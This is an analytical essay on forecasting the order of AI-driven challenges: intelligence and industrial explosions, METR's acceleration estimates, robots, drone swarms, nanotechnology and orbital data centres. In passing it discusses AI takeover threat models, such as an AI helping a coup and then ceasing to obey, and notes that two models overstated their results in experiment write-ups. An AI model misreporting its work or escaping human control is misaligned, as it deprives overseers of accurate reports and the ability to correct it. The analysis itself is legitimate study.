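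Christiano's reason for wanting them to stop concerns human power as well as AI. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thinks fixing this would take at least months. If a company built a superintelligence before then and paused because it seemed dangerous, a foreign government could steal it and carry on. Poor security would help a rival state seize power and make it harder for anyone to stop an AI that was getting out of control.

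A human takeover and an AI takeover could also happen together. Someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with weapons, communications and the work of officials who might otherwise object. Once the AI has replaced those officials, nobody can check on it. An AI with its own goals, perhaps still dependent on people for electricity and repairs, would have good reason to help the plotter succeed and then stop obeying. The human takeover would still come first, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, but perhaps by only a few weeks.

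## The case that no useful order can be forecast

AI may advance so quickly that challenges arrive only a few weeks apart. Even a correct forecast of their order would then be useless, because nobody could prepare for the next challenge in that time. Estimates of when each challenge will arrive may also be too uncertain for anyone to know the order.

### A silent intelligence explosion

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why the AI 2027 team expects superintelligence to appear inside a few companies before much else has changed. Sceptics usually expect a shortage of computing power to slow the improvement of AI, and regulation and the time needed to build factories to slow its spread through the economy. If both delays are serious, AI gets slightly better, automates slightly more of the economy, including some chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get slightly better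 again. This process takes decades, so society has time to meet the challenges separately.

AI 2027 argues that a shortage of computing power would slow AI research much less than sceptics expect. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and Alexander credits them with about half of AI's progress since 2020. Sceptics reply that researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so the AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster. The team calculates that, because each small gain would bring the next one sooner, superintelligence would follow in about a year.

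The public might see little of this. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during that year, because they would rather use their resources to improve the next model. Freely available models are a year or two behind, so they would only just have passed today's level when the leading company finished. There would be no time to pass a law, which would leave most decisions about safety to a few people inside the company.

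The survey is the weakest step in the argument, because "somewhat faster" was a guess about a kind of help the researchers had never had. Alexander did not treat the resulting speed as a central estimate, and suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario be read as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. In an AXRP interview released in August 2026 but apparently recorded earlier that year, Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's writers, gave a median of two years for getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence, and a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. If it does take that long, a forecast of the order would be valuable.

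AI 2027 does forecast some of the order. In its scenario, China steals the leading company's model early in 2027, and the American government becomes heavily involved before superintelligence arrives. The industrial explosion starts in 2028, a year after the intelligence explosion, so challenges that need only software still come somewhat earlier than those that need factories.

Events have also ruled out the strongest version of this case, in which no challenge arrives before an intelligence explosion. By autumn 2026, AI-assisted hacking had already become a problem for thousands of organisations, and no company had automated its research. An intelligence explosion that began in 2027 could still come before the remaining challenges.

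### Leaving the other challenges to superintelligence

People who expect a silent explosion often conclude that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is the only challenge worth preparing for. They reason that if the first superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other challenges will no longer matter, and that if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them.

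MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some challenges. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that shapes what people want, because both will probably arrive late. Even so, they would like a few people to become experts in each.

The disagreement begins with challenges that arrive before superintelligence can help. If a group uses moderately capable AI to seize a country, the group will also control any superintelligence the country later builds, so nobody else could use it to undo the coup. Even an aligned superintelligence could not bring back people killed in an earlier pandemic.

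Some preparation takes years, no matter how good the adviser is. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for several years, and replacing them can take months. The people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins will therefore probably be in charge when it ends. They will have to make decisions about subjects they may never have studied, with little time to learn.

Even a superintelligence can't help if the right people can't use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American and British officials who work on sensitive subjects cannot easily use the best models that everyone else can buy. Governments could change those rules and train their staff now. Companies could also decide in advance whether an AI adviser should flatter a president or challenge one, and whether it should help a politician gain power at the public's expense. During an intelligence explosion, a few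 months could determine whether good advice comes before or after the challenge it was meant to help with.

These replies are convincing, and the argument for deferral has a further problem. You can leave a challenge to superintelligence only if you know that the challenge will arrive after superintelligence and that nothing important has to happen sooner. That is a rough forecast of order, which separates the challenges that can wait for superintelligence from those that can't. The second group is small if superintelligence arrives in 2027, but could include most of the challenges if it arrives in 2036.

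Forethought considers a different reason to concentrate on the silent path, which is that a person's work might matter more there. If AI causes little visible trouble before superintelligence, few other people will be working on the problem, and today's world will be a fairly good guide to the one where it must be solved. On this path, Forethought would prioritize automating safety research and perhaps preparing for an agreed slowdown.

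Forethought is not persuaded, because extra effort may matter a lot on other paths too, and people outside the companies are often badly placed to help on the silent path. It also suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because a world like ours with superintelligence added is easy to picture. It objects mainly because it expects AI to change a great deal before superintelligence arrives, and the hacking of 2026 is good evidence for that.

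Lifland makes the more modest argument that people should concentrate on fast scenarios because they will have time to deal with slow ones later. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it doesn't help with a treaty or a hospital refit that has to start years before it is needed.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

In the first half of 2026, the evidence for a feedback loop was weak. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much. Claude Mythos might have been a sign of acceleration, but it was a single model, and an unusually large increase in computing power could explain it.

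Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but linked it to reasoning models, which people invented to work through a problem before answering.

Surveys and experiments with programmers have not settled the question either. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project collected estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, which ranged from 1.04 times, based on a METR study, to 4 times, based on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR had already concluded in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that newer models helped programmers much more than those of early 2025, and that its original method for running such trials had become unreliable.

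The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

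The estimate could easily be wrong. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. It also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, where you would expect AI to improve fastest. Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence from the published report to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR does not take payment for its work. But Anthropic chose to invite METR, and a company whose research had not sped up might have had less reason to do so.

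Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* describes an October 2026 report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own research, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

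Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reports an interview published on 29 November in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might have to help a great deal just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu might also have been referring to the few weeks after the report, or using the term more loosely.

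In October, Epoch AI ran a narrower test of whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

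This is compatible with METR's result. An AI that writes code quickly and runs experiments overnight can make human researchers much faster even if it rarely has a good idea of its own. A silent intelligence explosion would also require AI to supply good ideas, because people cannot remain the source of them while research becomes many times faster. Epoch AI's test is therefore more relevant than METR's, but it covered only one method and used models that were no longer the newest.

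METR's findings still changed some forecasts dramatically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

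They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That fits METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Speeding up progress 1.7 times is also a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for research in general, for example, it would take about 2.7 times as much cognitive labour. If you start instead from the 1.4-fold estimate that includes other companies, the same calculation implies that AI alone speeds progress up only about 1.3 times, and the case for 2027 becomes much weaker.

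The forecasters tried several ways of extending the trend. If the recent pace continues, the date is July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and a later date if they also require a small speed-up in May. These methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be.

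A fast intelligence explosion looks more likely than it did in summer 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the following year. METR also thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. But the step from doubling the speed of research to doing it without people is large, and only Anthropic has given outsiders this much evidence of even the doubling.

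### What past forecasts imply about the order

Surveys that cover several milestones at once can show how well experts predict their order. In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for the paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median forecasts were that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024, writing school essays by 2026, driving a lorry by 2027, working in a shop by 2031 and surgery by 2053. The researchers expected mathematics good enough for the top journals to come last of these, in about 2060.

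By December 2026 a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while people still staffed most shops and performed nearly all surgery. The experts were right that AI would master translation and essay writing early, but mathematics came before several jobs that they had expected AI to master decades before it.

Unlike mathematics, shop work and surgery need hands, so a forecaster who had simply put computational tasks first would have done better than the experts in the survey. The survey is evidence against trusting experts' intuitions about the order, but it also gives some support to the view that challenges needing only computation come first.

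The wording of a survey question can change a forecast more than the difference between two technologies does. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Yet machines that could do every task could presumably do every job too. If rewording a question can move the answer by 69 years, a five-year gap between two challenges in a survey is little evidence about which comes first.

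Professional forecasters use more consistent definitions, but their dates have also moved a long way in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the project said that its dates had hardly changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them. In November it found that, even under its fastest set of assumptions, it had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied.

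The interview with Lifland gives a set of dates from before most of these changes:

| Milestone | Lifland's median |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2032 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 2034–2035 |
| Superintelligence, well beyond the best humans | 2036 |

Lifland's forecast for the automated coder alone ranged from a 20% chance by the end of 2027 to a 75% chance by the late 2030s or 2040. Lifland's median wait between the first two milestones was 1.25 years, although their median dates in the table are two or three years apart. The gap in the table is larger because both the time until the first milestone and the wait after it could be very long. When two such quantities are added, the median of the total is larger than the sum of their medians. A list of median dates can therefore exaggerate the time between two challenges.

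Lifland's order in the table did not change when the forecasters moved their dates, but it could hardly have changed, because superintelligence includes everything that an AI at the level of top experts can do and so cannot arrive first. But hacking does not include persuasion, and a pandemic could come before or after mass unemployment. The stability of Lifland's order is therefore no evidence of how reliably anyone can forecast the order of these societal challenges.

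Some forecasters' views change quickly. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first said their dates were close to Kokotajlo's for automated coding and Lifland's for superintelligence. After checking their own numbers, they decided they were fairly close to Lifland on coding too, and admitted their views were not very stable.

Forecasts about digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences, are even more spread out. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in fields including philosophy, AI and forecasting. Their median estimates gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030, but only a 65% chance by 2100. These experts would probably put digital minds after the automated coder, but the ranges overlap so much that the opposite order would not be surprising. The two sets of forecasts also come from different groups of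 people, which may explain part of any gap between them.

### How likely a whole order is to be right

Uncertain dates do not make every order useless. Suppose a forecaster expects one challenge in three years and another in eight, using medians, and the uncertainty about each follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. This means that the forecaster has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the right date for either challenge. (All the numbers here are illustrative.)

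If the two dates are independent, the probability that the first challenge comes first is:

P = Φ( ln(8/3) ÷ √2 ) ≈ 0.76

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. But the dates of AI challenges are unlikely to be independent, because faster AI progress would bring most of them forward. If the logarithms of the two dates have a correlation of 0.7, √2 becomes √0.6 and the probability rises to about 0.90. So you can be very unsure when either challenge will arrive and still be fairly sure which will come first.

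| Median dates | Chance the first comes first, if independent | The same, if correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 years | 58% | 64% |
| 3 and 8 years | 76% | 90% |
| 3 and 25 years | 93% | 99.7% |

Forecasting which of two neighbouring challenges will come first is not much better than a coin toss, but it can be almost certain that an early challenge will come before a very late one. This holds only if the median forecast dates are sensible, which may not be the case. In 2016, experts would have given a high probability to shop work being automated before mathematics.

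A forecast of the complete order is usually less likely to be right than any single comparison within it. Putting five challenges in order requires four comparisons, one between each challenge and the next. If each comparison has a 90% chance of being right, the whole order has between a 60% and a 90% chance. The chance is 90% if the four comparisons are always right or wrong together, and 60% if no two are ever wrong together. If each comparison has a 76% chance, the range is 4% to 76%, which is too wide to be much use.

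Few decisions need the complete order, though. A government might have time to prepare for only one of two challenges before the first arrives, and then have time to prepare for the other. If one challenge has a 76% chance of coming first, the government should start with that one unless the other would do more than about three times as much damage. The threshold is about three because 76% is about three times the other's 24% chance. This resembles the AI companies' decision to guard against biological weapons before hacking.

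Speed changes this calculation even if it doesn't change the order. If everything happened ten times faster, the challenges expected in three and eight years would arrive in about four and ten months. The probability that they arrive in the expected order would still be 76% or 90%. But the government might need a year to prepare for each, so it would have to start on both immediately, and knowing the order would hardly help.

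### Challenges without a date

People may never agree on when some challenges have arrived. The clearest example is the moral status of AI, meaning whether its interests matter for their own sake. Researchers can test whether a hacking tool breaks into a system, but no accepted test can establish whether an AI has experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a consensus on which systems are conscious is unlikely, and that regulations should probably not depend on one.

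Companies have started to respond anyway. According to Business Standard, Anthropic announced a ban in October 2026 on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban took effect on 12 November and covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He has called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because it could make them very hard to control.

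One forecaster could put digital minds first in the order and another could put them tenth, and both could be right, because they may date the challenge from different events. One possible starting point is the first AI with experiences, which may already exist, may be decades away or may never come. Another is the point at which society must decide how to treat AI. A single company's rule for extreme cases is some evidence that this point has arrived, but most governments have not had to do anything.

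The time to prepare may end early on either definition, because companies that have built their business on AI with no rights would have a reason to resist changing the rules later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest researching now which rights a digital mind should have, such as owning property, making contracts or permanently leaving conditions it objects to. They would also consider requiring that any conscious AI be able to refuse tasks for good reasons. Such rights could give AIs a peaceful alternative to seizing power, but they could also give AIs more legitimate power that they could use to take over.

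Other grand challenges are just as hard to date. One group's values could become permanent through a series of small decisions, none of which looks decisive. Shared abundance has no arrival date if society never achieves it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that the inventions nobody has imagined may outnumber those on their list. Someone in 1925 who tried to forecast the order of the next century's challenges would have had no reason to include nuclear weapons, which arrived only 20 years later, or software.

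## Whether nanotechnology and space industry must wait for robots and factories

Most proposed orders end with nanotechnology and industry in space. Forecasters expect both to arrive so long after cyberattack and mass persuasion that this should be the easiest part of the order to get right, if the reasons for expecting a long wait are good. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give those reasons most fully in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough.

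They expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. Office workers leave behind documents and meeting notes that an AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one, but will need years to build millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the design.

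On their account, production grows first through people who take instructions from AI, then through robot factories that run themselves, and finally through nanotechnology. Some kinds of research may not speed up until this growth has begun, because they need more experimental equipment than the world now has.

### People taking instructions from AI

AI could raise physical production before anyone builds a better robot. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI that followed them all could correct mistakes, reorganise factories and coordinate large building projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would rise about tenfold, which they get by multiplying three gains:

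- Better workers might double output. In mostly manual jobs, the best worker in several hundred produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average one, and AI might bring everyone up to that level.
- Better-run companies might triple it. Companies two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
- Extra workers might double it again, as people whose office jobs have disappeared move into manual work.

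The product is 12, rounded to roughly 10. This estimate leaves out the machines that the extra workers would need. In the Solow model, having twice as many workers, each twice as good, raises output only 2.5-fold if they share the same equipment. Better-run companies bring the total gain to about 7.6-fold, which is still very large. A more serious problem is that advice may not turn an average worker into an excellent one, since part of the difference is strength, dexterity and practice. People may also refuse to work under constant supervision by a machine.

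If even half of this gain is real, the physical world could start to change soon after AI becomes good at planning, even without robots. Human workers directed by AI could build laboratories, chip factories and the first large robot factories.

### Robots that build robots

Human workers can only become so efficient, but growth could continue past that limit once machines do all the physical work of making more machines. One factory would make parts for the machines in another, and the whole network would grow without any single robot having to copy itself.

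Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate the network's initial doubling time, assuming today's machinery and unlimited AI to operate it. One starts from American manufacturers, who produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, if they made only more buildings and equipment, they would double their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, cutting the doubling time to a year or less.

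The other method starts with a single robot. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. It costs about $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the factory that makes it already exists. Building new factories takes time, and rushing them costs more, which raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. If AI also replaced the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost, the doubling time might fall back to about a year.

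The two methods roughly agree, though both depend on generous assumptions about what AI could do with existing equipment. Davidson and Hadshar state the result of their calculation more loosely, as "a few years".

Wartime production provides a check on these figures. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) collects cases in which demand for complicated goods suddenly jumped. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. If production of well-established kinds of robot accelerated by a typical wartime amount, it would double every 10 to 16 months. Wartime factories ran without AI, so doubling production in a year does not require superhuman engineering, though it might require a government with something like wartime powers, such as the power to order car makers to build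 tanks.

Growth would probably speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost of making one halves. Once the cost halves, the same effort produces twice as many robots, so the doubling time halves too. The table starts with a million capable robots and an initial doubling time of one year. In the right-hand column, the doubling time halves after every three doublings.

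| Number of robots | Years needed at a constant rate | Years needed if growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 3 | 3 |
| 64 million | 6 | 4.5 |
| 512 million | 9 | 5.25 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 5.4 |

If growth speeds up in this way, the wait for any number of robots would be at most six years, unless growth hit a physical limit first. More than half of that wait would be over by the time there were eight million robots. The date of an industrial explosion would therefore depend mainly on when the first million capable robots appeared and how quickly their numbers doubled over the next few years.

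Davidson and Hadshar look at organisms to estimate the physical limit on doubling speed. Some bacteria populations double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days, and rats can in about six weeks. In the table, robots would be doubling every six and a half weeks by the time there were a billion of them.

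This shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but rats find their food ready-made, whereas the robot network would have to mine ore, refine it and manufacture chips. Davidson and Hadshar also extend their cost curves to the point where robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough for 100 trillion humanoids. At that point, their middle estimate for the doubling time is a few hours. That estimate depends on a trend holding while the number of robots grows a billionfold, and they acknowledge that one type of machine that stayed hard to make could slow everything else down. The first few years of growth matter more for the order of challenges, and the estimates for those years are better supported by evidence.

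### Cotra's milestones

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes more precisely when machines stop needing people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to an industry if everyone who worked in it vanished.

At *adequacy*, removing the people would make output collapse, but not to zero. Farming has not reached this point because tractors do nothing without people, even though giving up machines would cut farmers' yields by well over 90%. At *parity*, removing the people would reduce output less than removing the AI. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output because they would only get in the way, as has been the case in chess for years.

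Cotra applies these levels to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. This gives six milestones. When she published them in 2026, she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and wouldn't have been totally shocked if it had already happened. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that.

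Redwood Research gives Cotra's median dates for parity as early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production. The Redwood author's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, but they use slightly different definitions, and their production milestone also requires AI to be at parity in winning wars. As with Lifland's dates, the gaps between these medians (about two and a half years for Cotra and nearly four for the Redwood author) overstate the typical wait between the milestones.

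Cotra expects the physical milestones to follow quickly because AI that had reached research supremacy would need far less data to learn a new skill, such as operating a robot or running a mine. Companies would then mainly have to install the AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to control.

These forecasts were made before METR's October report on Anthropic, which led other forecasters to expect automated AI research much sooner. If research parity came two years earlier but factories still took as long to build, physical challenges would fall further behind computational ones. Faster AI progress can therefore widen the gap between the early and late challenges, even while it brings every date forward.

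Production supremacy would also mean that AI beats people at practically any physical task with a measurable result. Cotra's examples include launching things into space and terraforming a planet. She thinks every country would rely entirely on an automated military by then. Space industry might start earlier with human help, but on her view it would certainly be possible by then.

### How long physical work takes

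In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also estimated when AI might reach a milestone she calls *self-sufficient AI*. This is a population of AIs, with the machines that support it, that could keep making more copies of itself if every human died. She thought AI might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about when AI will no longer need humans. Lee gave less than a 10% chance that this would happen within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

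Lee argues from robots that already work. In about 2020 he went to see Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunch along pavements. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, so he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but most places still had no delivery robots. Lee suspects that repairs and human assistance left too little profit. Waymo's driverless taxi software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but the company still needs years to replace most taxis.

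A general-purpose humanoid would be harder to build than either. The human hand has many touch sensors, moves precisely and heals when cut. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be useless to most employers, however clever its software. It is also cheaper for companies to buy a simple machine that does most of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Those remaining tasks would be spread around the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site.

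Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, it might take decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that software probably limits robots more than hardware does. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and manufacturers already know how to produce them. Chip companies would earn a great deal by automating production, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can supply. Chip companies would therefore train AI on their workers' unwritten knowledge long before anyone had to do without those workers. An AI that learned quickly could also improve at an unfamiliar job by trial and error. In her January post, Cotra doubted that regulation or habit would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a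 couple of years.

They disagree less about manufacturing than their dates suggest. Lee thinks going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. If the number of robots doubles every year, going from a thousand to a billion takes 20 years. They disagree more about when the good prototype will arrive and whether growth will then speed up.

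Lee's examples about the prototype all come from a period when people did the engineering, so they are good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about a world with millions of AI engineers. His point about repairs depends less on who does the engineering, because even AI engineers would have to run a joint for a long time, or trust an accelerated test, to find out whether it lasts ten years.

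Many challenges need much less than self-sufficient AI. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if robots did the rest. So even if Lee is right about how long robots will take, AI might direct people to build advanced weapons or rockets long before it could survive without human help.

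### Robots and drones in 2026

Recent work gives some support to Cotra's view that better AI can make existing robot designs useful, but it provides little evidence about repairs. In the debate with Lee, she pointed to Google DeepMind's videos from the year before, which showed general-purpose robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings. She expected this technology to improve noticeably within a couple of years, and said she would push back her dates for robots if it stagnated.

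Software has often made up for crude hardware, according to Denain and Rivière. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has had robots do high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. This partly answers Lee's point about hands, but not the one about robots wearing out.

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing, so the trend may not last. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

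Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if humanoids suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Combined with the table above, these figures would give the world a billion humanoids between about 2035 and 2040. Production could grow faster than they estimate, because they assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't yet help to build robots. But they only suppose the 2027 starting date, and Lee would expect it to be far too early.

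Manufacturers made about 16 million drones in 2025, a thousand times the number of humanoid robots. After Russia invaded Ukraine, production of small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera started in workshops, without traditional factories, and rose to more than two million a year. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027.

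Drone swarms should therefore arrive well before the other highly destructive technologies that need factories. A drone needs no hands and can be useful to an army even if it flies only once, so Lee's doubts about dexterity and durability hardly apply. Turning today's drones into a swarm mostly requires software that lets one person direct thousands of them. Developers can write much of that software and test it in simulation, but they must also find out how it copes with jammed signals and bad weather.

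Drone swarms will probably arrive after widespread AI-assisted hacking and before large robot workforces, but whether they come before biological weapons is much less certain. They could also make some seizures of power happen earlier, because a plotter might buy a swarm years before any country could replace its soldiers. The swarm could kill or frighten opponents, but it couldn't collect taxes or run a ministry.

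### Nanotechnology without a robot workforce

Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology after robot factories because they expect large machines eventually to reach a limit on how fast they can build things. Smaller machines can build faster because they have more surface for their weight, which lets them take in raw material more quickly. Bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than rats. Davidson and Hadshar cite *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer Eric Drexler analysed how machines made of precisely placed molecules might work.

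The same speed means that nanotechnology might not need a large industrial base. Suppose somebody made one machine that weighed as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, and that it and its copies each replicated every hour. With enough energy and raw material, there would be about a tonne of them after 60 doublings, or two and a half days. Robots would matter only if researchers needed them to invent the first machine.

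Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before any industrial explosion, in which case physical production could grow faster from the start. Cotra told Lee that AI might also become self-sufficient through such technology. In her scenario, superintelligent systems in a data centre would direct people and robots in biology laboratories to make small, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. She finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely. Lee expects that a smart enough AI would find some way to do it, but thinks it might take decades.

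Protein design is the most obvious starting point for nanotechnology. In 1981, Drexler proposed designing proteins as parts for molecular machines, then using those machines to build better ones. Living cells already contain a molecular factory, the ribosome, which assembles proteins according to genetic instructions. AlphaFold has made protein design easier. A laboratory can order the DNA for a new design and have bacteria produce the protein, so none of this work requires large numbers of robots.

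Chemists have doubted that the later steps are possible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in the early 2000s that a machine could not build things by moving individual atoms, because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit where the reaction happened and the atoms would stick to them. Enzymes control reactions well, but Smalley pointed out that they work in water and that living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that such machines wouldn't need fingers, because they would bring reactive molecules together in the right position to react by ordinary chemistry.

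A 2006 review by the US National Research Council took neither side. It accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such machines, but found that nobody could reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency. Better AI could greatly improve the calculations, but people would still need to build something and measure how often it went wrong.

In the arrival formula from the second section, the length of the research route affects when nanotechnology arrives much more than the number of robots does. With the formula's invented numbers, a molecular factory needed 50 years of ordinary research, mostly experiments, and arrived after 17.6 years. Without the four years of construction, it would still arrive long after the engineered pathogen. But suppose protein design offered a shortcut that needed no construction and only 20 years of ordinary research, with the same mix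 of thinking and experiment as the pathogen. It would then arrive after about 3.5 years if thinking can replace equipment, and about 11 years if it mostly cannot.

The shortcut might also produce something less versatile than general-purpose nanotechnology. A partly biological machine that could spread and copy itself would be dangerous even if it could build nothing else. Society would probably experience it as a biological weapon, and it would arrive at about the same point in the order as biological weapons. Machines that could build almost any object would still require the steps that Smalley doubted. A robot workforce is therefore more likely than not to come before mature nanotechnology, but this is one of the less certain parts of the usual order, particularly if superintelligence comes soon and robots are as difficult as Lee expects.

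### Data centres in orbit

Companies are not waiting for robots before they build in space. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) reports that each satellite in the Starmind network would be 70 to 75 metres long, about the length of a jumbo jet. According to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), the licence requires all million to be in orbit by 2040, which would mean launching an average of nearly 200 a day for 14 years.

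The computers for these satellites are at an early stage. On 1 December the chip company Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Each system contains 72 AI chips, and the first should launch in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*). If every Starmind satellite carried one, the complete network would have 72 million chips.

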